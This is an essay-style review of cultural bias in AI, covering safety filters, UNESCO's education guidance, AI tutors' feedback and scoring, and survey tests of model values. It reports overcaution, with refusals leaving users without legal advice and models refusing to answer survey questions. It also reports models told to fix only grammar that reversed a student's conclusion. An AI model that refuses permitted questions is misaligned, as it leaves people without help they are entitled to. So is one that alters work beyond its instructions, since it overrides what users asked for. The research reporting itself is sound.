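A safety filter can miss something people consider harmful, such as a local slur, or block something they accept. One of Oguine and colleagues' experts complained about nudity rules that do the latter. A stricter filter usually misses less harm but blocks more acceptable content. But a filter that handles a language badly can make both errors at once, letting a slur through while blocking a question about breastfeeding.

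Safety rules that block too much can cause harm, even if they seem cautious. For *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of language models in law, education and journalism. Those in the Global South tended to use the models for more ambitious tasks and were generally more positive about them, partly because they could use them in place of lawyers, teachers and journalists who weren't available. If a chatbot refuses to answer a legal question, a user in Toronto who can call a lawyer may only be annoyed, but a user in a remote village may be left without advice.

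Wrong advice is also more dangerous in that village, because nobody is there to correct it. Popken and Raman found that these ambitious uses increased both the benefits and the risks. A company therefore can't decide whether to loosen or tighten its rules from a shortage of lawyers alone. Popken and Raman recommend designing tests around specific risks to human rights, which at least makes a company consider how a mistake would harm the person who relies on the answer.

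The UN panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes uses unless developers have adapted and tested them for the local language and culture. This is sensible advice for a hospital that has an interpreter. But human translators are scarce for many of the languages that machines translate badly, so a clinic that rejects a poor machine translation may have no translation at all. It might reasonably use the system to ask patients where they feel pain, but not to translate drug instructions.

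### When a majority endorses the harm

Local judgement is least reliable when the harm falls on a local minority. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of a country, all its members find a post about them harmful, and 20% of everyone else agrees. Only 24% of the population objects, so a majority vote would allow the post. To block it, the minority would need the support of about 47% of everyone else.

In 2017, Myanmar's security forces killed, tortured and raped members of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove many others from their homes. *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Amnesty International's finding that Facebook's algorithms had intensified hatred of the Rohingya in the months and years before. Werdmuller adds that Facebook's staff had received at least fifteen warnings, and blames the company for expanding in Myanmar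 without hiring enough people to deal with local needs.

More local staff would have helped Facebook recognise the hateful posts. But if it had asked a representative sample of Myanmar's population to label them, the majority might well have approved many of them. Facebook needed both people who understood the posts and a rule that a local majority could not overturn.

This is a good reason to have a fixed minimum, and the obvious source is human rights, as Prabhakaran and colleagues proposed. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Even this rule is disputed, and the United States ratified the treaty but exempted itself from any duty under this rule to restrict speech its constitution protects. But the dispute is about how much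 speech to ban, and it does not justify attacking the Rohingya.

Governments can also use a minimum standard to justify censorship. For example, a government could describe criticism of its army as incitement and ask companies to block it everywhere. Companies can reduce this danger by limiting the minimum to serious harms with identifiable victims and leaving matters such as swearing to local labellers. The minimum should not cover brand endorsements.

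Someone still has to decide whether a particular post counts as harmful. Members of the targeted group are often best placed to explain what an insult means and what has happened when people used it before, so their labels deserve more weight than their numbers would give them. But they should not have a veto, because a group can try to silence its own members. A woman who criticises her religious community's marriage rules may need protection from that community, even if most of its members find her post harmful.

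## UNESCO and human-centred AI in education

UNESCO began advising governments on human-centred AI in schools in 2019, two years before its members adopted their general recommendation on AI ethics. Its first text, the *Beijing Consensus on artificial intelligence and education* (2019), came out of a conference it organised with the Chinese government. At this stage, "human-centred" mostly meant under human control. The participants, including 50 ministers and vice-ministers, agreed that AI should be "human-controlled and centred on people" and that machines cannot displace teachers.

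By 2023 pupils were using ChatGPT, and UNESCO put more emphasis on what they might lose. *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, which it published that year, assesses the risks to human agency, equity, cultural diversity and "plural opinions and expressions". A year later UNESCO published two competency frameworks setting out what students and teachers should learn about AI. In the student framework, "human-centred" now described a pupil's skill. A human-centred mindset means that students "understand and assert their agency in relation to AI", according to the New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO's *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers*. The teacher framework also starts with human agency, then moves on to accountability and social responsibility.

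In 2025 UNESCO again addressed governments' obligations to pupils in a report, *AI and Education: Protecting the Rights of Learners*. According to Government Technology, UNESCO warned that AI could erode human rights and worsen inequality without strong safeguards, and urged governments to focus on people instead of technology.

The texts changed more in their treatment of culture. The word "cultural" occurs once in the 44 paragraphs of the Beijing Consensus, in a list of characteristics, such as gender and disability, that should not affect the quality of anyone's education. Another paragraph covers pupils who study in a language other than their mother tongue. By 2023 UNESCO wanted criteria for eliminating cultural bias and more data in minority languages, according to the World Economic Forum's *Generative AI has disrupted education* (2023). UNESCO wrote in the summary of *AI and the future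 of education* (2025), its anthology of 21 short pieces, that unequal access helps determine "whose knowledge, values and languages dominate" the systems that influence education.

That is close to the critics' own objection. Under the 2019 wording, a ministry could give every child the same American AI tutor, as long as it worked equally well for all of them. The 2025 wording gives the ministry a reason to examine what the tutor teaches.

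The anthology's authors are still unevenly spread across regions. Of the 33, nine list American universities or colleges, four list South African ones, and none lists an institution in Latin America. Affiliation is a rough guide to where authors come from, though. Báyò Akómoláfé is Nigerian and Abeba Birhane was born in Ethiopia, but both list Western institutions.

Hosting a conference outside the West may also do little to change whose values the resulting text reflects. The preamble to the Beijing text includes "the shared future for mankind", a phrase from Chinese foreign policy. China Daily (2019) reports that a speaker used almost the same words when setting out China's plans for working with UNESCO. But an American software company could have written the passages on personalised learning.

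### The learner in UNESCO's texts

UNESCO's texts describe much the same learner, who follows a flexible path at any time and place, collects certificates for "individual learning outcomes", judges AI tools critically and asserts their own agency. An editorial in The UNESCO Courier (2026) links learning to "individual autonomy, free will and, by extension, freedom".

Other writers have started from the teacher, the community or the land. Han Yu, a Confucian of the Tang dynasty, defined a teacher as someone who passes on the Way, imparts knowledge and resolves doubts. An AI tutor can impart knowledge and resolve many doubts, but the Way is a way of living. Teachers pass it on partly by example, which an AI tutor can't do because it has no life of its own.

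Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, complained in *Education for Self-Reliance* (1967) that colonial schools had encouraged individualism. He wanted schools to run their own farms or workshops, and pointed out that exams do not measure a pupil's character or willingness to serve. Personalised software might have helped pupils in such schools with arithmetic, but it would not have taught them to work together.

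In *Look to the Mountain* (1994), Gregory Cajete, a Tewa educator from New Mexico, describes indigenous education as rooted in a particular land and its stories, ceremonies and ancestors. On this view, someone who learns the lesson elsewhere misses part of it, because the place is part of the subject.

UNESCO's texts leave room for some of this. The Beijing participants wanted "human interaction and collaboration between teachers and learners" to stay at the core of education, and the *Courier* editorial endorses sociability as well as autonomy. Some contributors to the anthology criticise personalised learning. Carla Aerts calls for learning to become social again, and Paul Prinsloo of the University of South Africa asks in a chapter title whether adaptive learning is "infantilizing". But a ministry can easily count the pupils who passed a test at their own pace and has no comparable figure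 for what a class has learned to do together, so the social aims are easier to neglect, even if everyone agrees with them.

### UNESCO, governments and technology companies

*Artificial intelligence as a site of global educational governance*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Education Policy*, examines UNESCO's role. Scapin (2026) summarises its subject as the tension between human rights principles, member states' priorities, rapid digital change and the influence of large technology companies. According to Downes (2026), it covers UNESCO's policy guidance, its tools for teachers, and its surveys of how countries include AI in their curricula. It finds a "structural decoupling" between UNESCO's stated commitments and how it carries out policy. The suspicion is that UNESCO, which should be supporting human rights and development, may treat AI in education as a chance to expand its own role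 in governance.

Such a gap is easier to find in UNESCO's programmes than to explain. One likely cause is that UNESCO cannot compel its members to act. The Beijing participants asked governments to "consider" their recommendations in accordance with national laws and policies, so a ministry could ignore all of them without breaking a commitment. The participants also invited UNESCO to work more with the private sector, which gives companies a recognised role but isn't evidence that companies changed the wording of any text.

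UNESCO could reply that governments are adopting AI anyway and need help. In April 2026 it launched an observatory in Chile to support Latin American and Caribbean governments as AI tools spread through their schools, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches regional observatory on AI in education* (2026). One test of the observatory's independence will be whether it publishes unfavourable results about tools its members have already bought.

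Companies can affect what happens in classrooms without having influence at UNESCO. Pesek (2026), in *Rethinking Education Governance in the Age of AI*, argues that people outside the school system make many educational decisions when they design the software. A company that sells an AI tutor has already decided how the tutor marks an essay, what it praises and which examples it suggests.

### An AI tutor reads an essay

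Suppose Jiwoo, a 13-year-old Korean speaker at an American school, writes an essay in English on whether schools should require community service. An AI tutor comments on the essay, scores it, suggests phrases and offers a revised version. Researchers have studied each of these steps, though not always with school pupils.

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four language models 600 essays by American eighth-graders and asked for feedback that would help each pupil revise. Half of the essays were about community service. They then repeated the request for the same essays with an added sentence about the pupil, for example that the pupil was Asian or had an "English language learner designation".

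With the English-learner label, the models' comments mentioned verbs, spelling and apostrophes more often, and evidence, reasoning and counterarguments less often. The essays were the same with and without the label, so the label alone had changed the advice, although an English learner may well need more help with grammar.

For each label, Tan and colleagues picked out the 20 words that best distinguished its feedback. They then measured what share of the feedback those words made up, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic:

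| Label | Share of feedback without the label | Share with the label |
|---|---|---|
| English learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |

Some increase was almost inevitable because the researchers chose words that were more common with the label, then counted them in the same feedback. The words themselves are better evidence. The words for Asian pupils included "respect", "family" and "polished", and feedback from one model included advice to capitalise "I" to show "self-respect and attention to detail".

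Pupils labelled Black, Hispanic or Asian also got more praise and less substantive criticism than those labelled White. Jiwoo might read that her cultural perspective is valuable, while a White classmate with the same essay learns how to answer an objection. Earlier research found that human teachers do this too, partly because White teachers fear seeming racist. The experiment used American stereotypes and fairly old models, including GPT-4o, and did not measure whether anyone's writing improved. Still, its results are a good reason not to try to make an AI tutor culturally sensitive just by telling it a pupil's ethnicity.

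The evidence on scoring is less clear. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a language model to score 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The writers came from 11 first-language groups, and human examiners had sorted their essays into low, medium and high bands. Within each band, the model scored speakers of European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher, on a five-point scale, than speakers of Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Among essays that the examiners had rated low, the model rated 51% of the European group's as medium, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

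The gap may reflect differences in essay quality rather than bias, because each band is wide. The examiners put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of the Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' medium essays were probably nearer the top of the medium band. Gayed acknowledges that differences in quality could explain the gap and that the data cannot rule out bias.

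Gayed's figures for all 11 languages give some support to the innocent explanation. Within each band, the model tended to give higher scores to language groups with more essays that the examiners had rated high, with a correlation of about 0.94. The pattern doesn't simply favour Europeans, since the examiners rated Hindi speakers nearly as high as German speakers, and the model also scored Hindi speakers above average. However, the examiners may have had biases, and the model learned to score from 480 essays marked by people.

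### Whose examples and whose style

An AI tutor can also influence what a pupil writes. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indian and 58 American adults to write four short texts in English. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. When Indian participants wrote about a favourite food, GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first, and when they wrote about a festival, it always suggested Christmas first.

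With AI, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Indians moved towards the Americans' natural style more than Americans moved towards theirs. Indians writing about Diwali often described acts of worship when they wrote without AI, but with it they tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which could describe a festival almost anywhere.

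The suggestions had less effect on what people chose to write about. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI chose Christmas as their favourite festival, as did five of the 36 who wrote with it, almost the same proportion. People seem to have resisted the obvious suggestions better than the subtle ones.

AI can influence Americans in the same way. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, the researchers counted signs of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies, per 100 words. Compared with emails they wrote alone, Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer of these signs when they received direct drafts, and Americans used 4.9 more when they received indirect drafts. Drafts in a participant's own cultural style changed the count by only about 0.2 for the Japanese and 0.5 for the Americans.

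We would expect roughly this if people keep most of any draft they receive, as these participants did. A tutor with Korean defaults would presumably change an American pupil's writing much as one with American defaults changes Jiwoo's. In practice, the influence runs mostly one way if most pupils use tools with American defaults.

Revision can change the structure of an argument as well as its wording. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a model revise 1,375 student essays under three different instructions. The essays improved, but variation in how their parts fitted together fell by 70% to 78%. The perspectives they covered became more varied, and more specific instructions also increased the variety in depth of argument. A school that can change its AI tutor's instructions therefore has some control over how uniform the essays become.

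One of the instructions was to improve "logical coherence between paragraphs". That could be a problem for a pupil who uses *gi-seung-jeon-gyeol*, a four-part form known in Korea in which the third part turns to something apparently unrelated before the conclusion connects it to the rest. A tutor might treat the turn as a digression and delete it. This is untested because the experiment did not include essays in this form, but a school could easily check it.

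AI revision can change what an essay argues, even when the writer is American. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. Extensive use of AI led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side.

They also had three companies' models revise student essays from 2021. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model told to correct only the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. All three models pushed the essays in a common direction, away from anything the students had written. The tutor's default style may therefore be partly its own rather than simply American.

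Some pupils may want this uniformity. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that AI rewriting makes it harder to detect a writer's first language from an English abstract. The researchers had a model rewrite every abstract, so they treat the result as an upper bound on the effect in practice. Jiwoo might be glad to lose such traces if her teachers lower her marks for them.

### Critical thinking in other traditions

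Critical thinking and choice are not exclusively Western aims. Confucius told students not to yield even to their teacher when goodness was at stake. He also personalised his teaching, giving two of them, Zilu and Ranyou, opposite advice. Han Yu wrote that pupils need not be inferior to their teachers, and Nyerere wanted schools to develop an "enquiring mind".

Modern surveys give modest support to this reply. Agarwal and colleagues also measured their participants' values, and Indians and Americans differed significantly on eight of the ten, but not on self-direction. However, the sample was small, and the Indian participants used an English-language website for paid studies, so they may have been unusually independent.

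Critical questioning can also protect pupils from a dominant group in their own country. In 1976 pupils in Soweto marched against the South African government's order to teach some subjects in Afrikaans, and the police opened fire on them. The pupils were defending their community by defying their schools. A Dalit girl in India might also benefit from asking an AI tutor about caste if her teacher avoids the subject, as long as the tutor doesn't repeat the stereotypes that researchers have found in many language models.

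The reply defends critical thinking better than it defends having a pupil work alone with a tutor. *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026) recommends that students first discuss a question among themselves, using their local knowledge, then consult AI and judge its answer as a group. The paper presents this as a partial remedy for cultural bias. This approach fits Nyerere's idea of a school fairly well and keeps the critical judgement that UNESCO wants. The teacher would still have to make sure that the most confident pupils didn't decide what counted as local knowledge.

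### What to check before adopting a tutor

In 2023 UNESCO described schools and universities as "largely unprepared to validate the tools". Most schools could not repeat the experiment on feedback labels, because the patterns became stable only with about 300 essays per label. A ministry could do it for all of them. This fits Pesek's proposal that central authorities set safeguards while schools choose and adapt their tools. Before approving a tutor, a ministry could:

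- Submit the same essays with different names, ethnicities and first languages. Teachers who can't see these details should then compare how much advice each version gets on evidence and argument.
- Compare the tutor's scores with detailed marks from several local teachers, separately for each first language. Broad bands like those in the TOEFL data would leave the cause of any gap unclear.
- Submit good essays in local forms and in the languages pupils actually use, including mixtures, and see what the tutor calls a mistake.
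- Ask for grammar corrections only, and check that the writer's conclusion has not changed.
- Check who can see pupils' essays and how old a pupil must be to use the tutor alone, since UNESCO recommends privacy rules and an age limit.

A school would then need to know whether it can remove labels from pupils' profiles and change the tutor's examples, whether teachers can overrule a score, and whether pupils can reject a suggestion without losing marks. Teachers could try the tutor with one class for a few weeks and compare its comments with their own. They should ask pupils and parents separately what they think of it, because a parent may like the tutor's deference to family values for the same reason that a child finds it useless. Some communities may decide that only elders should teach certain lessons, such as the stories of a particular place.

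## Testing the cultural values of language models with opinion surveys

GPT-4o's tendency to suggest Christmas to Indian writers is one of its defaults, but a school or ministry would want to know how far such defaults extend. To find out, researchers give language models questionnaires that pollsters have already given to people around the world, and see which country's answers the model's most resemble. Most of the questions come from the World Values Survey, which academics have run since 1981, or from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They cover subjects such as religion, divorce and trust in government, whereas the surveys of people's priorities asked only about AI principles.

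### How the comparison works

Researchers first express the model's answer to each question as a percentage for each option. They can read off the probability the model assigns to each option, ask the question many times and count the answers, or tell the model to state the percentages. They then compare these percentages with the shares of people in a country who chose each option, and average the result over all the questions.

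Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, set out this method along with a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. Their similarity score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance:

$$S = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}}$$

Here *p* is the model's share for each option, *q* is the country's share, and *m* is the average of the two. With base-2 logarithms, the score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

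Suppose a model answers a yes/no question 60% yes and 40% no, and a country answers 70% yes and 30% no. The average is 65/35. The two sums come to about 0.0078 and 0.0081, so the square root of their average is about 0.09 and the score is 0.91. Against a country that splits 30/70, the same model still scores as high as 0.74, even though the model and the country favour opposite answers.

The score also does not depend on the order of the options. If everyone in a country agrees strongly with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" scores zero, and so does one that always answers "disagree strongly". Many researchers now use the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how many steps along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match the country's. Scores from studies that use different measures are therefore not comparable, even when they all run from 0 to 1.

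### The first results, from 2023 and 2024

Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave one of the company's models the 2,556 questions in GlobalOpinionQA, of which 2,203 come from Pew surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. This is roughly what we would expect, since most of the model's training text was in English and most of the people who gave feedback on its answers were North American.

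The model's answers could differ noticeably even from those of the countries they matched most closely. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. About 41% of Americans chose the economy, as did 83% of Russians.

Durmus and colleagues then added the question "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" to the prompt for six countries. The model's answers moved closer to those of people in the named country, but sometimes by relying on a stereotype. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, a share similar to that in the United States. When the prompt mentioned Russia, the model gave that answer a probability of 73.9% and explained it by referring to Orthodox Christian morality.

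Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not reliably bring the model's answers closer to the opinions of people who speak those languages. When asked in Turkish whether the government should be able to stop people calling for violent protests, the model defended free speech, although 57% of Turkish respondents had said the government should have this power.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used only ten questions but covered 107 countries and territories. The 2024 version tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and placed each on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and political participation.

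All five models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country, which they call cultural prompting. This reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought the three newest models closer to between 71% and 81% of countries. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose to 2.43 because its default answers already nearly matched Finland's and its portrayal of an average Finn was less accurate.

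### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still lean the same way by default. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared eight models with people in 66 countries on 144 questions. GPT-5 had the highest average similarity, at 0.86 on a scale based on the Wasserstein distance. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, was more similar to people in the United States (0.90) than to people in China (0.82) or Egypt (0.79).

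DeepSeek is not unusual among Chinese models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares ten Chinese and ten American models on questions about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable, and on a separate questionnaire about moral values. Both groups answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. The lean was about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models on the first set of questions, and there was no significant difference on the second. The Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values, so it is unlikely to have intended this. The result also challenges the expectation that local developers will remove a foreign bias just by being local.

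Naming a country in the prompt now seems to bring models' answers much closer to that country's values than it used to. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested how well GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash represent 40 countries. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's position on their version of the map. Naming the country cut this distance to between 0.15 and 0.24, a reduction of 61% to 71%. In Tao and colleagues' test, the reduction for GPT-4o was 35%. The two studies used different scales, countries and ways of asking, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress.

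Four of the five countries and territories with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia: Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The models' answers also resembled older surveys, lagging each country's most recent one by an average of 4.5 to seven years. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically captured only 45% to 68% of the change. A young person in a fast-changing country could therefore get an outdated picture of its values from the models.

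Translation also seems to help more than it used to. Liu and colleagues found that asking in Chinese raised the models' average similarity to China from 0.81 to 0.84, and adding an instruction to answer as a Chinese person raised it to 0.86.

The wording of the instruction makes a large difference. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared three ways of mentioning a country, using 101 questions and 13 combinations of language and country. The models started with average gaps of 0.31 to 0.37, where 0 is a perfect match. The table shows how much of the gap each wording closed, and negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

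| Model | "I am from..." | "Answer as if you are from..." | "How do you think someone from... would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | -0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction of what a typical person from the country would say worked best for three of the four models. But someone in Amman who wants advice is more likely to mention being from Jordan than to ask what a typical Jordanian would say. For GPT-5.4, mentioning the user's country closed about 2% of the gap, while asking for a prediction closed about 21%. High scores for cultural prompting may therefore be a poor guide to the answers ordinary users get.

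The models adjusted well on religion but much less well on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in India than the survey found, and failed to predict the unusually high trust that people in China reported.

Language models show a similar tendency when they give advice on personal problems. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored 840 answers from three models to dilemmas about topics such as marriage and work, covering ten countries. On average, the advice was more individualist than the surveys suggest, most of all for Nigeria. For Japan it was less individualist, apparently because the models relied on a traditional image of the country that current survey answers don't support.

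However, models can be closest to Western countries without resembling them. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 survey respondents. Most of the models were further from their nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other. About half of the 21 models they examined most closely also gave less varied answers than the people of any country. Some of the distance may come from the test itself, because the models responded to specially written scenarios while the people answered a questionnaire, but it would still be too simple to say that these models have American values.

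### How much depends on the way of asking

Studies of the same model can produce conflicting results. In Liu and colleagues' test, telling GPT-5 to answer as a Chinese person raised its similarity to China from 0.83 to 0.90. But *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) lists GPT-5 among the models that could not adapt to China, although the older GPT-4o could.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell had already argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that such results depend too much on how researchers ask their questions. They used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test three assumptions behind most of these studies.

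The first assumption is that a model's answers are stable. Khan and colleagues took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. Neither change affects the meaning, but the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries compared, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also looked for preferences that a questionnaire might miss. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters as pairs in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models judged 600 pairs. Their preference between individualist and collectivist letters changed with the number of points on the rating scale, and with whether the prompt described the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a careers coach. It did not change significantly when the models had to give reasons.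 The effect of changing the role is weaker evidence of instability than the effect of reordering the options, because a coach might reasonably judge a letter differently from a manager.

The second assumption is that a model matching a culture on a few issues will match it on others. Khan and colleagues grouped countries using only one or two of six cultural dimensions, and found that this predicted the grouping based on all six little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so a short questionnaire summarises people poorly too.

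Prompting language models to represent a culture did not make their answers closely match those of its people. With one published prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. A prompt that software had optimised on some of the survey data reduced this to 1.94. Even then, Brazilians' answers would have been a better guide to Jordanians' views than the models' answers were.

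That comparison probably makes the models look worse than they were. Each model picked one option per question, while the human figures appear to be national averages. A real Jordanian picking one option would also differ somewhat from Jordan's average. Daryani and colleagues asked for percentages instead and got much closer matches, but they also used newer models.

Khan and colleagues also showed that a single design choice can produce a striking finding. Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between lives in different countries and reported that it valued lives in some countries more than in others. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

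They say that their results do not make survey tests "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers publish their plans before running an experiment and that others then try to overturn the results by changing the method.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put Tao and colleagues' ten questions to 12 models in 30 wordings, some neutral, some friendly and some combative. The tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, about GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Two models refused so many questions that Nguyen and Ahmad could not place them on the map. One of them, a model for Arabic speakers, refused to answer a question about national pride.

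The models still leaned Western. All ten that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on the self-expression side of the map, including four from Chinese developers. They suspect that the questionnaire may be partly responsible, since it has only ten questions, all asked in English. But Haslett and colleagues found a similar lean with other questions and with prompts in Chinese, so English can't be the whole explanation.

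Random variation and changes of wording outweighed the "cultural signal" in 42% of the cases that could be measured. This signal is how much the models differ from one another, so it would be zero if every model leaned towards Western values by the same amount, however large. The 42% is therefore a good reason to distrust rankings of models, or a claim that one model's values are Dutch and another's Swedish, but it does little to weaken the finding that nearly all the models lean the same way.

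### From questionnaires to real situations

Even a stable answer to a survey question may not show how someone would want a chatbot to handle a problem. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recruiting more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for a dataset called Re³Culture. Each participant filled in two standard values questionnaires. They then chose realistic situations they thought important and distinctive in their culture, ranked the values that mattered in each, and wrote the answer they considered right.

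The questionnaires were almost useless for predicting these rankings. When a participant had ranked two values in a real situation, their own questionnaire gave the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yao and colleagues used a language model to translate the participants' rankings into the questionnaire's categories, which may have weakened the measured link somewhat. But the order of values also changed with the subject. Across the four cultures, conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law and social justice, while the reverse was true by about three to one in questions about personal life choices.

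This is a problem for both the tests and the contrast between individualists and collectivists. A model that learned from a questionnaire that Koreans value conformity could give a Korean student bad career advice.

Yao and colleagues also question whether a model can learn values from people's choices between two answers, a common way to train chatbots. They examined existing conversations about values and controversial subjects in which users had explained their choices. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A company that hired people in Cairo to pick the better of two answers would therefore learn much more about which answers they find clear than about Egyptian values.

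People who reach the same conclusion may have different reasons. One participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first stressed accuracy and the second stressed public safety and social order. They might well disagree about a true report that caused a panic, so Yao and colleagues want researchers to ask people directly which values guided their answers.

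### Matching a country and treating its people well

All these scores measure how closely a model's answers match people's opinions. Wedgwood and colleagues stress that a good match does not make an answer right, and that nobody should treat the survey results as an ideal. GlobalOpinionQA includes the statement "On the whole, men make better business executives than women do." In a country where most people agree, a careers chatbot could improve its score by agreeing too, but it would then give women worse advice.

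A model can also score perfectly while serving individuals poorly. Suppose 70% of a country would answer yes to a question and 30% would answer no. A model that says yes to a random 70% of users and no to the rest matches the country and scores 1. But it agrees with only 58% of its users, because it often gives people in the minority the majority's answer, and vice versa. A model that always says yes agrees with 70% of users and never with the minority, and it scores 0.59. If a model explained both views and let the user decide, most of these tests would have to count that as a missing answer.

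National averages hide minority views. In Re³Culture, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.31, compared with 0.35 between cultures. Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that averaging is a simplification and that it is unclear what a model should do when people in one country disagree. A model could match India's averages closely and still repeat the caste stereotypes that other tests have found.

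Prompting by nationality can make this worse. When Yao and colleagues had models simulate members of each culture, the models' answers varied less than real people's. The answers matched those of adults under 45 better than those of older adults, and in Singapore they matched those of the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than those of smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly every case, they were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves valued.

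A user who mentions being from Russia may therefore get advice based on what Russians are assumed to think. That might help someone who wants to know how the neighbours will react, but it would be unhelpful to the 42% of Russians who see nothing wrong with sex outside marriage. Before adjusting its advice, a chatbot could ask whether the user wants to know how others will react or wants advice that fits their own views.

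Researchers could test for this directly by writing requests from several people in the same country, such as a devout grandmother and an atheist student in Jordan who both want advice about a family wedding. People like them could then judge whether the answers were accurate, respectful and useful. This would cost far more than a questionnaire, and the judges would sometimes disagree, but it would show whether the model helps the student or only describes the average Jordanian.

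## Changing who writes the rules: public input and Māori control of data

People who want to correct authorship bias in AI have tried two main approaches. In a consultation, a company or research team asks members of the public how AI should behave. The answers can influence a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but the company is free to ignore them. Under community control, the people who supply data decide who may use it, and sometimes build the AI system themselves. They can refuse a company access, but only to data they hold.

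### How 1,002 Americans wrote a constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles. The model produces pairs of answers, an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle, and the model learns to give more answers of that kind. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* quotes one of Anthropic's original principles, which favoured the answer "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience". To apply this principle, an AI system had to guess what most of the world would object to.

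Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco non-profit, then tried getting principles from the public (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but couldn't do the same for race because of the limits of the survey company's tools. After problems with the data in a pilot, they also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family.

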